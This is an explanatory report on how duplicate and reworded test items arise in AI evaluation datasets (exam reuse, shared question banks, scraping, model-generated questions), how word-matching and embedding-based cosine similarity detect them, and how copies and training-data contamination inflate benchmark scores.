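# Duplicate and near-duplicate items in AI evaluation datasets: how they arise, how embeddings find them, and how they inflate scores

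## Test items, their copies, and how embeddings compare them

Duplicate items in an AI benchmark are test questions that occur more than once, either word for word or reworded. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare AI systems, mostly language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Many benchmark builders take their questions from professional exams, mock tests and online quizzes. These sources share questions, so the same question can easily enter a dataset twice. It can also appear in the text a model learned from. Either kind of copy can change a model's score without any change in its ability. Inflation is the part of a score that comes from duplication rather than from the ability being tested.

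An item is one test question, made up of a stem (the question text without the answer options), the options, the answer key and, in some datasets, an explanation of the answer.

### What a score estimates

The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. People report such a score because they expect it to hold for other questions of the same kind, and often to indicate a broader ability such as reasoning.

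*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out a statistical framework for AI evaluation. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Duplicates don't make benchmark accuracy wrong as a description of the set, but they cause problems when researchers use it to infer generalized accuracy.

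That inference depends on treating the questions as a random sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) models them as draws from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The observed accuracy s̄ then estimates the population accuracy, and for n independent items marked right or wrong, its standard error is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly has an accuracy of 86%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (pp, the unit for differences between two percentages) and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 89%.

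The n in the formula has to count separate draws. If the 500 items were 250 pairs of exact copies, and the model always answered both copies alike, n would be 250 and the standard error would be 2.2 pp. Even without copies, test prompts are generally not a random sample from the distribution of interest, according to Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. Duplicates are a departure from random sampling that a benchmark builder can at least look for and fix.

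The items must also be new to the model. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score higher than they would on unseen data. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site and whose best scorers are the models that had the site in their training data. Such scores could be stable from one run to the next and still measure memory of particular solutions.

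### What counts as a copy

An invented medical question shows the distinctions that a builder has to make.

| Item | Stem | Options | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Which of the following is a sign of scurvy? | bleeding gums; bowed legs; night blindness; goitre | bleeding gums |
| Exact duplicate | which of the following is a sign of Scurvy? | goitre; night blindness; bleeding gums; bowed legs | bleeding gums |
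| Near-duplicate | A patient has scurvy. Which of these findings would a doctor expect? | as in the original | bleeding gums |
| Templated question | Which of the following is a sign of rickets? | as in the original | bowed legs |
| Same stem, other options | Which of the following is a sign of scurvy? | corkscrew hairs; butterfly rash; clubbed fingers; bull's-eye rash | corkscrew hairs |

An exact duplicate has the same text as another item, apart from formatting. Some dataset builders treat the order of the options as formatting too. In *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025), a Romanian biology dataset, two items are duplicates if they have the same question text and the same options in any order. But reordering the options can change the letter of the correct answer, which can mislead anyone who uses copies to check the answer keys. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues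 (2026) ran such a check on TMMLU+, an older benchmark of Taiwanese exam questions. In their check, 322 groups of copies seemed to have conflicting keys when they compared letters, but only one did when they compared the text of the answers.

A near-duplicate asks for the same thing in other words, so that whoever can answer one item can answer the other, but the boundary is not sharp. In *Near-duplicate Question Detection*, written with shopping sites and question forums in mind, Dammu and Alonso (2024) count two questions as near-duplicates if they have similar intent and seek similar information about the same entity. They include the pair "Is the battery on the iPhone 14 decent?" and "How good is the battery on the best-selling smartphone?". This definition is too loose for a test, because answering the second question also requires knowing that the iPhone 14 is the best-selling phone.

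Studies of training data often use the term "semantic duplicates" for training examples that share a test item's meaning or solution but little of its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training example as a semantic duplicate only if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one case from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, the task is to write a function that flattens a nested list. They found such a function in a model's training data, with different variable names and a different method. Under their definition, the training problem can be more general than the test item, so someone who can solve the test item might well fail the training problem.

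The rickets question is a separate item, not a copy. Templated questions share a wording pattern but ask about different facts, and a student may know the signs of scurvy but not those of rickets. Deleting either question would lose a valid item. The last row of the table is harder to classify by eye because its stem is identical to the original's, but a student who remembers the bleeding gums may never have heard of corkscrew hairs. In "which of the following" questions, the options contain much of what is being asked, so comparing stems alone will pair items that test different knowledge.

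### Where copies sit

Builders commonly divide a dataset into a training split of labelled examples for a model to learn from, a validation or development split for tuning, and a test split for the reported score. Copies of an item can appear within a test set, across the splits of one dataset, across datasets, or in a model's training text.

Paraphrased copies can outnumber verbatim ones within a single dataset. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) reports duplicates among 420 questions that language models generated. Eleven texts appeared verbatim more than once, which made 22 items redundant. A human audit found 36 further clusters of questions that paraphrased the same task and had the same answer key. Merging all of these left 346 distinct tasks. Of the 74 surplus items, 52 were paraphrases that a search for identical text would have missed.

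Huang and colleagues found 821 duplicate groups in TMMLU+ (a duplicate group is a set of items judged to be copies of one another), covering 1,720 of its 23,072 items. Of these groups, 431 spanned different splits, and 136 of the 20,160 test items, under 1%, also appeared verbatim outside the test split. If a developer trains on the splits that hold the copies, this becomes train-test overlap, because the model learns from labelled versions of questions on which it will later be tested. The share was larger in MedExpQA, a medical dataset. *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection* (Wu, Yu and Rus, 2026) found four of 125 test questions in the pool from which it drew training examples, and removed the four before scoring. *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* dealt with the problem while the dataset was being built, by giving each duplicate group a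 shared identifier and keeping all its members in the same split.

Datasets overlap when their builders draw on the same source. Huang and colleagues took their questions from the Taiwanese ministry that had supplied most of TMMLU+, and dropped 2,948 items that matched items in TMMLU+. If they had kept those items, a developer who trained on one benchmark and tested on the other would have had overlap between training and test data, even if each dataset's own splits were sound.

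Contamination is the wider term for test items, or copies of them, appearing anywhere in a model's training data, including web text that nobody labelled as exam material. Benchmark builders can seldom inspect that text. Spiesberger and colleagues used the model Olmo 3 for their main experiments because its training data are open.

### Matching by wording

Methods that compare wording are cheap and easy to explain:

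- Exact match after normalisation removes differences such as capital letters and extra spaces from both texts and then tests whether they are identical.
- Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.
- N-gram overlap looks for runs of n consecutive words that two texts share; one filter that Spiesberger and colleagues reproduce, from the GPT-3 language model, used runs of thirteen.
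- TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of texts that contain it, and then compares the weights of two texts.

A rule that looks for matching runs of thirteen words can't work on a nine-word stem like the scurvy question unless the text includes the answer options. Shorter runs avoid this problem, but they also match stock phrases that thousands of exam questions share.

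A more basic problem is that questions can share most of their words but differ in content, or have the same content in different words. Jaccard similarity, another simple measure, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the total number of distinct words in both. The scurvy stem and the rickets stem share seven words out of nine, for a score of 0.78. The scurvy stem and its reworded copy share only four out of fifteen, for a score of 0.27. Any cut-off low enough to catch the reworded copy would also catch the rickets question, which is not a copy.

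### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. As Baidya (2026) describes in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, the usual models split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a list of numbers for each token that also depends on the tokens around it. They then combine these lists into one for the whole text, often by averaging, in a step called pooling. The result has a fixed length, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, however long the text is. Two texts can have close embeddings without sharing a word, whereas TF-IDF treats such texts as unrelated because its list has one place for each word in the vocabulary and zeros in nearly all of them.

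The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), a·b = 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each list has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have similarity 1 because they point the same way and the measure ignores length. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at a right angle, so their similarity is 0. The meaning of a value such as 0.96 depends on the model that produced the embeddings, and the value is not the probability that two texts are copies.

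Baidya makes the same point about training: a model trained to put paraphrases close together will not necessarily put a question close to its correct answer. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is an example with some bearing on benchmark filtering. Its designers did not train it to compare whole sentences. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes two conventional ways to get a sentence embedding from it, by averaging the token lists from its last few layers or by taking the list of one special summary token. Averaging works better, but neither works well according to *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which found BERT's unmodified embeddings "rather unsuitable" for cosine similarity. On seven tests of sentence similarity, they did worse than an average of GloVe vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed list whatever its context.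 The paper's own model, also called Sentence-BERT, is a version of BERT with further training for such comparisons, and it did much better.

In two examples from Dammu and Alonso, Sentence-BERT gives reworded questions higher similarity scores than word matching does. They compared their question about the iPhone 14's battery with "How acceptable is the battery on the iPhone 14?" and got a Jaccard similarity of 0.6, after removing common function words, and a cosine similarity of 0.97. For "Does the iPhone 14 last long enough on a single charge?" the figures were 0.25 and 0.74. These pairs were chosen as illustrations and don't measure error rates. They also show that copies do not all score near 1, so a builder needs a threshold, the similarity above which a pair is treated as a possible duplicate. A lower threshold finds more copies but also more false pairs. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a toolkit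 that writes exam questions about MRI scans in multiple sclerosis, uses both string matching and embeddings. It marks questions as near-duplicates during generation if their string similarity is at least 0.90, and it also runs an embedding check with a cosine threshold of 0.90 on questions that draw on several sources.

### How the builders of MedExQA filtered their questions

MedExQA is a medical benchmark built from the kind of material that is likely to contain copies. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected its questions by hand from freely accessible online sources, including mock tests and online exams. The questions cover five specialties that other benchmarks had neglected, including occupational therapy and speech language pathology. The dataset has 965 items, with 940 in the test set and 25 in a development set, and each item has two explanations of the answer.

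Kim and colleagues removed duplicate questions and explanations, then eliminated similar questions using what they call "BERT cosine similarity analysis". They do not report a threshold, the number of items removed, the pooling method, or whether they compared stems alone or stems with options. The 965 remaining items alone form 465,130 pairs, so they must have used some rule to decide which pairs were too similar. Without that rule, nobody can repeat the filtering or judge how strict it was.

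It is also unclear which model Kim and colleagues used for the filtering step. The paper cites the original BERT there, but "BERT" may be loose shorthand for a model of the Sentence-BERT type. They used one of those, a sentence transformer, for a separate plot comparing MedExQA with other medical benchmarks. If they used plain BERT for filtering, the results in *Sentence-BERT* give reason to doubt how well the similarities separated reworded copies from questions that merely looked alike.

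In one later check, Wu and colleagues merged the development and test sets of MedExQA, converted the question text to lower case, standardized the spacing and removed one duplicate. They compared the questions without their answer options, so the pair could be a true copy that the original filtering missed or two items with the same question but different options. Exact matching cannot detect reworded questions, and it is unknown how many of those remain in MedExQA.

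## How question banks and web scraping produce duplicates

Many of the duplicates in exam-based benchmarks existed before the benchmark was built. Examiners reuse questions over the years and share them between related exams. A single exam paper seldom contains the same question twice, but pooling hundreds of papers puts the copies in one dataset.

### Examiners reuse questions

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues built a test of teaching knowledge from Chile's national exams for teachers (*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, 2025). They extracted 9,978 multiple-choice questions from 192 exams from 2017 to 2023, covering different subjects and school levels. The education ministry had said on its website that it would reuse questions, but not how many. In many years, more than 30% of the questions also appeared in another year, and in 2020, an outlier, most did.

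These figures depend on a fairly loose matching rule. Lelièvre and colleagues treated two questions as duplicates if their edit-distance similarity was above 90 out of 100, for either the stem alone or the stem with its options. Some looseness was necessary because the exam papers from 2021 to 2023 were scans, and software makes small mistakes when it reads text from images. But the rule can also match different questions, because changing one decisive word in a long stem leaves the similarity above 90, and two items with the same stem can have different options. The rule may also have missed some copies. Lelièvre and colleagues describe the matching after describing how a language model translated each question separately from Spanish into English. If the matching used the English text, two translations of one question could have differed enough to fall below the threshold.

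The final benchmark has 1,143 questions, down from 9,978. Duplicates account for only part of that drop, because an expert also removed questions that were unclear, too specific to Chile or not about teaching.

Taiwan's national exams provide a much larger count under a stricter rule. For the exam half of OpenTWBench, published in October 2026, Huang and colleagues parsed 11,621 papers from fifteen years of these exams and extracted 629,343 items. They identified each item by its stem and sorted option texts, so two printings match if the examiners only shuffled the options, but not if they changed a word. Under this rule, 265,736 of the items, or 42%, were reprints of an item from an earlier year, and the team kept one version of each.

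They also report 31,312 duplicate groups. If these groups account for all the reprints, each contains about 8.5 extra copies on average. Questions recur across exam categories as well as years, which would help explain such a high number.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) reports that questions in the LEK, Poland's final exam for medical graduates, repeat across consecutive years or return in very similar form. The paper's benchmark pools 4,728 Polish-language questions from 26 editions of the exam, so it probably contains repeats, but the paper does not count them.

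### What copies reveal about answer keys

Duplicates can help benchmark builders find errors in the answer key. Two copies of the same question should have the same correct answer, so a disagreement between their keys points to an error. Huang and colleagues used this check on TMMLU+, the older Taiwanese benchmark. It has 821 groups of duplicates, and keeping one item from each group would remove 899 of its 23,072 rows, or 3.9%.

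All but one of the 322 apparent conflicts came from comparing the letters of the correct answers. In the scurvy example from the previous section, "bleeding gums" is option A in the original and option C in the exact duplicate, so a program that compares letters reports a conflict. Comparing letters can also miss a real conflict, if both copies have the key A but list their options in different orders, so that A is a different answer in each. Comparing the text of the correct option avoids both problems. The one true conflict was a chemistry item about counting polymers, with the answer 5 in one row and 7 in another.

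TMMLU+ would have looked unreliable to anyone who counted 322 conflicts in its 821 groups, since 39% of its repeated questions would have had a wrong key somewhere. The rate is 0.12% when only one group has a conflict.

Of the 136 test items that the audit found verbatim outside the test split, 22 had a copy in the training split. The rest had copies only in the validation split or in the pool of solved examples that evaluators can put in a prompt before the real question. An evaluator who draws examples from that pool could show a model a test question with its answer.

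The count of 431 groups that span different splits overstates this risk, because at most 136 of them can contain a test item. At least 295 have all their copies outside the test split. These copies waste space and can distort training, but they do not reveal test answers.

Huang and colleagues ran the same check on their own exam questions and found 27 apparent conflicts among the 31,312 groups, an agreement rate of 99.91%. They then examined all 27 by hand:

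| Cause of the apparent conflict | Groups |
|---|---|
| The question depends on a figure that the extracted text lacks | 14 |
| The answers differ only in spacing or punctuation | 9 |
| The examiners had rewritten the options | 1 |
| The question refers to a patient case outside the item | 1 |
| The official keys disagree | 2 |

One of the two true conflicts concerns how much of a ship's cargo belongs in the lower hold for stability. The official answer was one third in 2012 and two thirds in 2014. Comparing answer texts can also create false conflicts, such as the nine differences in spacing or punctuation, unless the program removes such differences first.

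The 14 cases with missing figures show that the duplicate count can include items that aren't duplicates. Two items can have the same stem and options but show different electrocardiograms, which makes them different questions. Comparing the answer keys exposes such a pair only if the correct answers differ. If both electrocardiograms show the same condition, the pair still counts as a duplicate with matching keys. A later filter removed many items that depend on figures, but the number of groups wrongly counted as duplicates is unknown.

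Agreement between copies is also limited evidence that their answer key is correct, because examiners may reprint a question together with its wrong key. Comparing copies reveals a wrong key only when the copies disagree.

### Question banks that share items

Some examining bodies keep a bank of questions and draw each exam from it. Related exams can have separate banks that share many items, so a researcher who combines the banks gets those items twice.

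*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) combines two question banks from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One has 2,140 questions for operators of pressurized water reactors, and the other has 2,149 for operators of boiling water reactors. Both cover components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. To compare the questions, Hwang and colleagues converted the text to lower case and deleted everything except letters and digits. The 4,289 questions had only 3,227 distinct texts, and 2,069 questions had the same text as at least one other. These 2,069 questions therefore formed 1,007 duplicate groups, with just over two questions each on average, which is consistent with most groups pairing one question from each bank.

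The study aimed to train a language model on the banks and test it on past exams, so copies between the two sets were a more serious problem than copies within the banks. The test set had 14 exams of 50 questions each, but three of the 700 questions had been deleted from the public copies, which left 697 to score. Before training, Hwang and colleagues removed 711 bank items whose text matched a test question. They did not remove copies within the remaining training data, so a question common to both reactor types could still count twice in training.

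Each NRC exam had forty questions taken directly from the bank, five modified versions of bank questions and five new ones. Exact matching also missed the modified questions because their text differed from the originals, so the training data still contained the original versions of questions in the test.

To find out how much this mattered, Hwang and colleagues compared the 124 scored test questions that had no exact match in the banks with every training item. They measured cosine similarity using TF-IDF weights computed on three-character sequences instead of whole words. For 62 of the questions, the closest training item had a similarity above 0.90, and for another 31 it was between 0.75 and 0.90. These total 93, but 14 papers with five modified questions each should contain only 70 modified questions. Part of the difference may come from formatting, which can prevent an exact match between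 two printings of the same question. Some of the 93 may also be distinct questions that look alike, since manual inspection found both near-identical questions and variants that differed in substance.

Dropping all 93 questions barely changed the result. The best version of the model answered 79.77% of the original 697 questions correctly and 79.80% of the remaining 604. It therefore got 74 of the 93 right, or 79.6%, which gives no sign that the surviving related questions raised the score.

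However, only 124 questions were checked for close variants in the training data. The training data no longer contained exact copies of the other 573, but it may still have contained reworded versions. If so, overlap could have raised the score on the 604 comparison questions too.

### Scraped exams

Benchmark builders who cannot get exam papers from the examining body often collect them from websites where candidates or revision services have posted them. KMMLU, a Korean benchmark of expert knowledge with about 35,000 questions, came from such a source. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found 5.36% duplication within its test set and 5.46% overlap between its training and test sets. They used a longest-common-sequence algorithm, which measures how much text two questions share in the same order, but did not report how much shared text counted as a match.

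KMMLU draws on hundreds of exams, and Hong and colleagues attribute such copies to questions that related exams have in common. On this account, scraping brought together copies that the examiners had already made. Several people uploading the same exam paper can also create copies, and the study does not separate the two kinds.

Duplicates within a dataset can also cause overlap between its training and test sets. If a builder assigns questions to the sets one at a time, without first grouping the copies, some questions will have copies in both.

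Lasik and colleagues provide more direct evidence that exam questions spread across the web. They searched for the questions in the autumn 2023 edition of the LEK, leaving out the answers, and had a language model judge the resulting pages. Of 194 pages, 169 contained the same question or an equivalent one, and 36 also contained the correct answer. Many of the pages belonged to paid revision portals, which show the question but keep the answer for subscribers. Some of the pages with answers were on free flashcard sites. A CAPTCHA restricts automated access to the official archive, so most of the pages were presumably copies made by others.

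The same search found much less for the PES, the exam that Polish doctors take after specialist training. No top result contained both a question and its answer. Lasik and colleagues attribute the difference to demand for study materials, which is smaller for the specialist exams than for the LEK, which every doctor who wants to practise in Poland must take. A benchmark builder who scrapes a popular exam therefore has more reason to expect copies. But the audit examined only one page per question, so it can't show how many sites carried each question. Neither this study nor the KMMLU study measures how many duplicates enter a benchmark because the same question was uploaded more than once.

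Hong and colleagues built two replacements for KMMLU and handled duplicates differently in each. For KMMLU-Redux, they kept only the most recent exam for each of 100 technical qualifications, which prevents duplicates from reuse across years. Related exams can still share questions, so they also searched for the remaining copies and removed them, leaving 2,587 questions. For KMMLU-Pro, they downloaded recent professional licensing exams from government websites. They compared its 2,822 questions with KMMLU's training and validation sets and a large collection of web text, and found no matching runs of words.

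### Repeated wording patterns

Question writers often reuse a sentence and change the fact it asks about. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, has 119 questions about Colombian municipalities. Questions that share a template are usually not duplicates, but any method that relies on similar wording will tend to match them.

In Taiwan's exams, different questions sometimes share an entire stem. Between 2014 and 2019, examiners in mechanical ventilation asked "Which ventilation mode does the figure below show?" in six different questions, which had three different correct answers among them. In the sample of 22,021 exam items that Huang and colleagues use to compare models, 247 items have the same stem as another item. A rule that matched stems alone would have discarded 128 of them, although each has its own set of options. The rule for the Chilean exams accepted a match on the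 stem alone, so it would have counted such items as duplicates.

### Many questions from one text

Benchmark builders increasingly have language models write questions from textbooks or articles, which can produce duplicates even when no examiner reuses a question. A chapter has a limited number of central ideas, and a model given the same chapter and instructions each time has no record of its earlier questions unless the builder includes them in the prompt, so it may repeat them. In *Agents-as-Peers*, 74 of the 420 generated questions were surplus copies.

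*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with two defences against duplicate questions. The pipeline produced 1,854 questions from 84 chapters in five textbooks on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. One model wrote and revised the questions, and a second checked them.

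The pipeline first tries to prevent duplicates through the prompt. Once it has accepted questions from a chapter, it includes them in the next request and tells the model not to write near-duplicates. Under the prompt's definition, two questions are duplicates if they test the same concept or sub-skill, rely on the same main method or can be solved with the same reasoning steps, even if the wording, numbers and scenario differ.

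This standard is stricter than the one most builders apply to human exams. It would count two questions that ask for the present value of different payments as duplicates, although a textbook might include both as practice. It also goes beyond this report's definition of a near-duplicate, because someone who knows the right method can still make an arithmetic mistake on one of the two.

The second defence is a filter that runs once a chapter is complete. It computes an embedding of each stem together with its correct answer. It then goes through the questions in order and discards any whose cosine similarity to a question it has already kept is above 0.90. The filter removed 151 questions, so the instruction in the prompt had not been enough. Measuring how many repeats the instruction did prevent would take a comparison run without it.

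The removals were uneven:

| Subject | Questions drafted | Drafts per chapter | Removed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1,060 | 20 | 33 |
| Personal finance | 220 | 20 | 14 |
| Corporate finance | 800 | 40 | 104 |

Corporate finance lost about 13% of its drafts, compared with 3% for machine learning and 6% for personal finance. The pipeline may have asked for twice as many questions from each corporate finance chapter as from each chapter in the other subjects. That could explain the difference, because a model is more likely to repeat itself on the fortieth request than on the twentieth. The per-chapter count assumes that each finance topic corresponds to one chapter, as the paper's description suggests. Islam and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the subject or the textbook could also be responsible.

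Experts read every question from a random tenth of the chapters and found no duplicates within any of them. The prompt and the filter also work within one chapter at a time, so copies between chapters go unchecked. The machine learning questions come from three textbooks, whose 53 chapters cover only 40 listed topics, so two books that explain the same theorem could lead to two versions of the same question.

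Huang and colleagues built the half of OpenTWBench about everyday life in Taiwan differently. They divided 924 articles into 2,972 passages and had a model draft one question from each passage. Spreading the questions out makes it less likely that two will test the same fact, but a fact can appear twice in one article, and several articles can cover the same person or place. The filters they list for this set do not compare questions with one another.

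### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The counts for the human-written exams range from about 5% to nearly half, but they measure different things.

| Source | What the figure counts | What counts as a match | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean teacher exams (Lelièvre and colleagues) | questions in one year that recur in another | edit-distance similarity above 90, with or without options | over 30% in many years |
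| Taiwanese exams (Huang and colleagues) | reprints of an earlier item | same stem and options, in any order | 42% |
| TMMLU+ (Huang and colleagues) | items with at least one copy | same stem and options, in any order | 7.5% |
| Reactor-operator banks (Hwang and colleagues) | items with at least one copy | same letters and digits in the question text | 48% |
| KMMLU (Hong and colleagues) | duplication within the test set | long shared sequence, cut-off not reported | 5.36% |

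A duplicate rate can count every item in a duplicate group or only the surplus copies. In the reactor-operator banks, 48% of the items have a copy, but keeping one item from each group would remove only 25%. The KMMLU paper does not specify which kind of rate its 5.36% is, so the share of surplus questions could be about half that.

The matching rules differ as well. Exact rules miss every reworded copy, so the figures for Taiwan and the reactor-operator banks leave those copies out. The looser rule for Chile can find some of them, but it also pairs questions that only look alike. None of the figures reliably estimates how many near-duplicates a dataset contains.

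The share of surplus copies also depends heavily on the size of the collection, even when the rule and the source stay the same. Surplus copies made up 42% of the 629,343 items that Huang and colleagues extracted from Taiwan's exams, but only 3.9% of the about 23,000 items in TMMLU+, which draws largely on the same exams. A small selection will often include one copy of a repeated question and leave out the others, so a benchmark with few duplicates may still come from a source that often repeats questions.

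## Finding near-duplicates with embeddings, step by step

Exact matching misses reworded questions, so builders who want to find those usually compare embeddings. The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the text that represents each item, such as the stem followed by its options.
2. Compute an embedding of each text and divide it by its length.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of items, or of each item and its nearest neighbours.
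4. List the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold.
5. Join the listed pairs into groups.
6. Decide which members of each group to keep.

Most builders remove exact copies first, which takes little compute and leaves fewer items to compare. Each of the six steps involves a choice, so two builders who follow them can end up with very different datasets.

### Which text to embed

The choice of which text to embed matters most when question stems contain little information. Albano, Firmani and colleagues (2023), in *NLP-Based Management of Large Multiple-Choice Test Item Repositories*, worked with 798 Italian questions from a government programme that teaches digital skills to public employees. Several stems asked only which of the following statements was false. The team embedded the questions in three ways and computed the similarity of all 318,003 pairs each time.

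| Text embedded | Pairs at 0.5 or above | Pairs at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Stem alone | 37,902 (11.9%) | 3,781 (1.2%) |
| Stem and correct answer | 49,439 (15.5%) | 4,360 (1.4%) |
| Stem and all options | 47,274 (14.9%) | 3,836 (1.2%) |

These counts don't show which text works best, because nobody had labelled the true duplicates in the collection. A higher count could mean more copies found or more false pairs. The 2023 paper lists advantages of each approach without choosing between them. In a shorter paper, *Resolving duplicates in Large Multiple-Choice Questions Repositories* (2024), the same team prefers including all the options, particularly for questions with identical stems.

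Their argument is a good reason not to use the stem alone, since questions with identical stems would then have a similarity of 1. But adding only the correct answer would also separate such questions, so the argument isn't a reason to prefer either of the two longer texts.

Embedding a question with all its answer options can work less well than embedding it with only the correct answer, as the scurvy and rickets questions from the first section show. Their stems differ by one word and their options are the same four signs, so most of the combined text is identical. With only the correct answers added, one text ends in "bleeding gums" and the other in "bowed legs", which makes them easier for the model to tell apart. Including all the options also makes a real copy look less similar when an examiner has reprinted a question with new wrong options. A builder who does include them all should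 put them in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, because reordering the same words can change the embedding.

### Embedding and normalising

Albano and colleagues chose their embedding model by comparing four candidates on five hand-picked pairs of questions. The questions in each pair shared a topic, such as blockchains or email, but were not duplicates. The team preferred the model that gave high similarity within pairs and low similarity between them. This favoured a model that puts different questions on the same topic close together, but a duplicate filter has to keep those questions apart. A better test would include both reworded copies and different questions on the same topic.

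Embedding models also have a maximum input length. In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) used three models with a limit of about 512 tokens on benchmarks with prompts of up to about 2,280 tokens. They split long prompts into pieces of 510 tokens and averaged the pieces' embeddings, giving longer pieces more weight. If the software cuts off the excess instead, a prompt with a long patient history may lose its last sentence, which is often the question.

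Normalising means dividing each embedding by its length, so that every embedding has length 1. The computer can then find the cosine similarity of two embeddings by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the products. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) from the first section become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. This is the same value as before, but the computer no longer has to work out two lengths for every pair.

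### Comparing the pairs

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, has 14,042 test items and therefore 98,581,861 pairs. With embeddings of 384 numbers, comparing them all takes about 38 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds. Most benchmarks are small enough to compare every pair this way.

But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. The 629,343 items from Taiwan's national exams form about 198 billion pairs, roughly 2,000 times as many as MMLU's. Retrieving only the most similar items for each question helps at that size. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) uses FAISS, a software library for this kind of search, with a setting that guarantees finding the true nearest neighbours. Faster settings can miss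 some of them.

The number of neighbours retrieved for each item should be larger than the biggest group of similar items a builder expects. SimpleQA has 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, so each has 118 others like it, and a list of 100 neighbours would miss at least 18 of them.

Another way to save work is to compare only items that are likely to match. *CapProbe* (2026), a benchmark that uses questions about images to test detailed captions, compares questions only if they concern the same image. That is reasonable when each question depends on its image. With exam questions, comparing only within one subject would miss copies that appear in exams on related subjects.

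### Choosing a threshold by inspection

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to try some values and read the pairs they produce. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) did this at Google when they built *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaner version of SimpleQA. They first made sure that no two questions shared a source page, which reduced the set from 4,326 to 3,095. They then embedded the remaining questions with Google's Gemini Embeddings and found that a cut-off of 0.77 worked well for finding questions that were too similar. Removing these left 2,871 questions.

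Next, they compared the wording of the remaining questions using TF-IDF and manually reviewed all cases with a similarity above 0.4. This left 2,664 questions. The two filters removed similar numbers, 224 and 207. The second found groups that the first had missed, such as questions about which episode of *South Park* contains a particular event. An embedding filter can therefore miss questions that a simple comparison of words will find.

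Most of Haas and colleagues' examples are templated questions, not duplicates. For instance, they removed a question about when the Colombian town of Turbo was founded and kept one about when Tipacoque was created. This suited their aim of making the benchmark more varied, but a benchmark builder who wants to remove only copies would need to change the cut-off, embed different text or check the pairs by hand.

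Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) also chose a threshold by inspection in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, which uses questions people had typed into a medical chatbot. They tried several thresholds, read the groups each one produced, and settled on 0.75 because they judged those groups neither too narrow nor too broad. This judgment is subjective, so another team could reasonably have chosen a different value.

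The right threshold also depends on how the pairs above it are handled. *Physics-R1* (2026), a collection of physics problems, uses a threshold of 0.85 to find candidates for a language model to judge. A low threshold makes sense there because the model can reject false matches, and it rejected most candidates scoring below 0.95. A builder who deletes every pair above the threshold without such a check risks removing items that aren't duplicates.

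### Choosing a threshold from the distances

A team from Meta and two US universities introduced SMART filtering in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024). The method sets its threshold based on the data. The team embedded each question together with its options using a Sentence-BERT model, then computed cosine distances between the embeddings. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so close copies have distances near 0.

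The team then drew a smooth curve through the distribution of distances and used the distance at its first peak, starting from zero, as the threshold. They counted any pair with a smaller distance as similar. The peak stayed in almost the same place whether they used all the pairs or only each question's 100 nearest neighbours.

This method adapts to the dataset and the embedding model, and another team could repeat it without agreeing on which pairs look alike. But every such curve has a first peak, even if the dataset contains no copies. The peak may then come from questions that merely share a topic, and the method will still classify many of them as similar. If the peak does come from copies, a threshold at its top still misses the copies on the far side of the peak.

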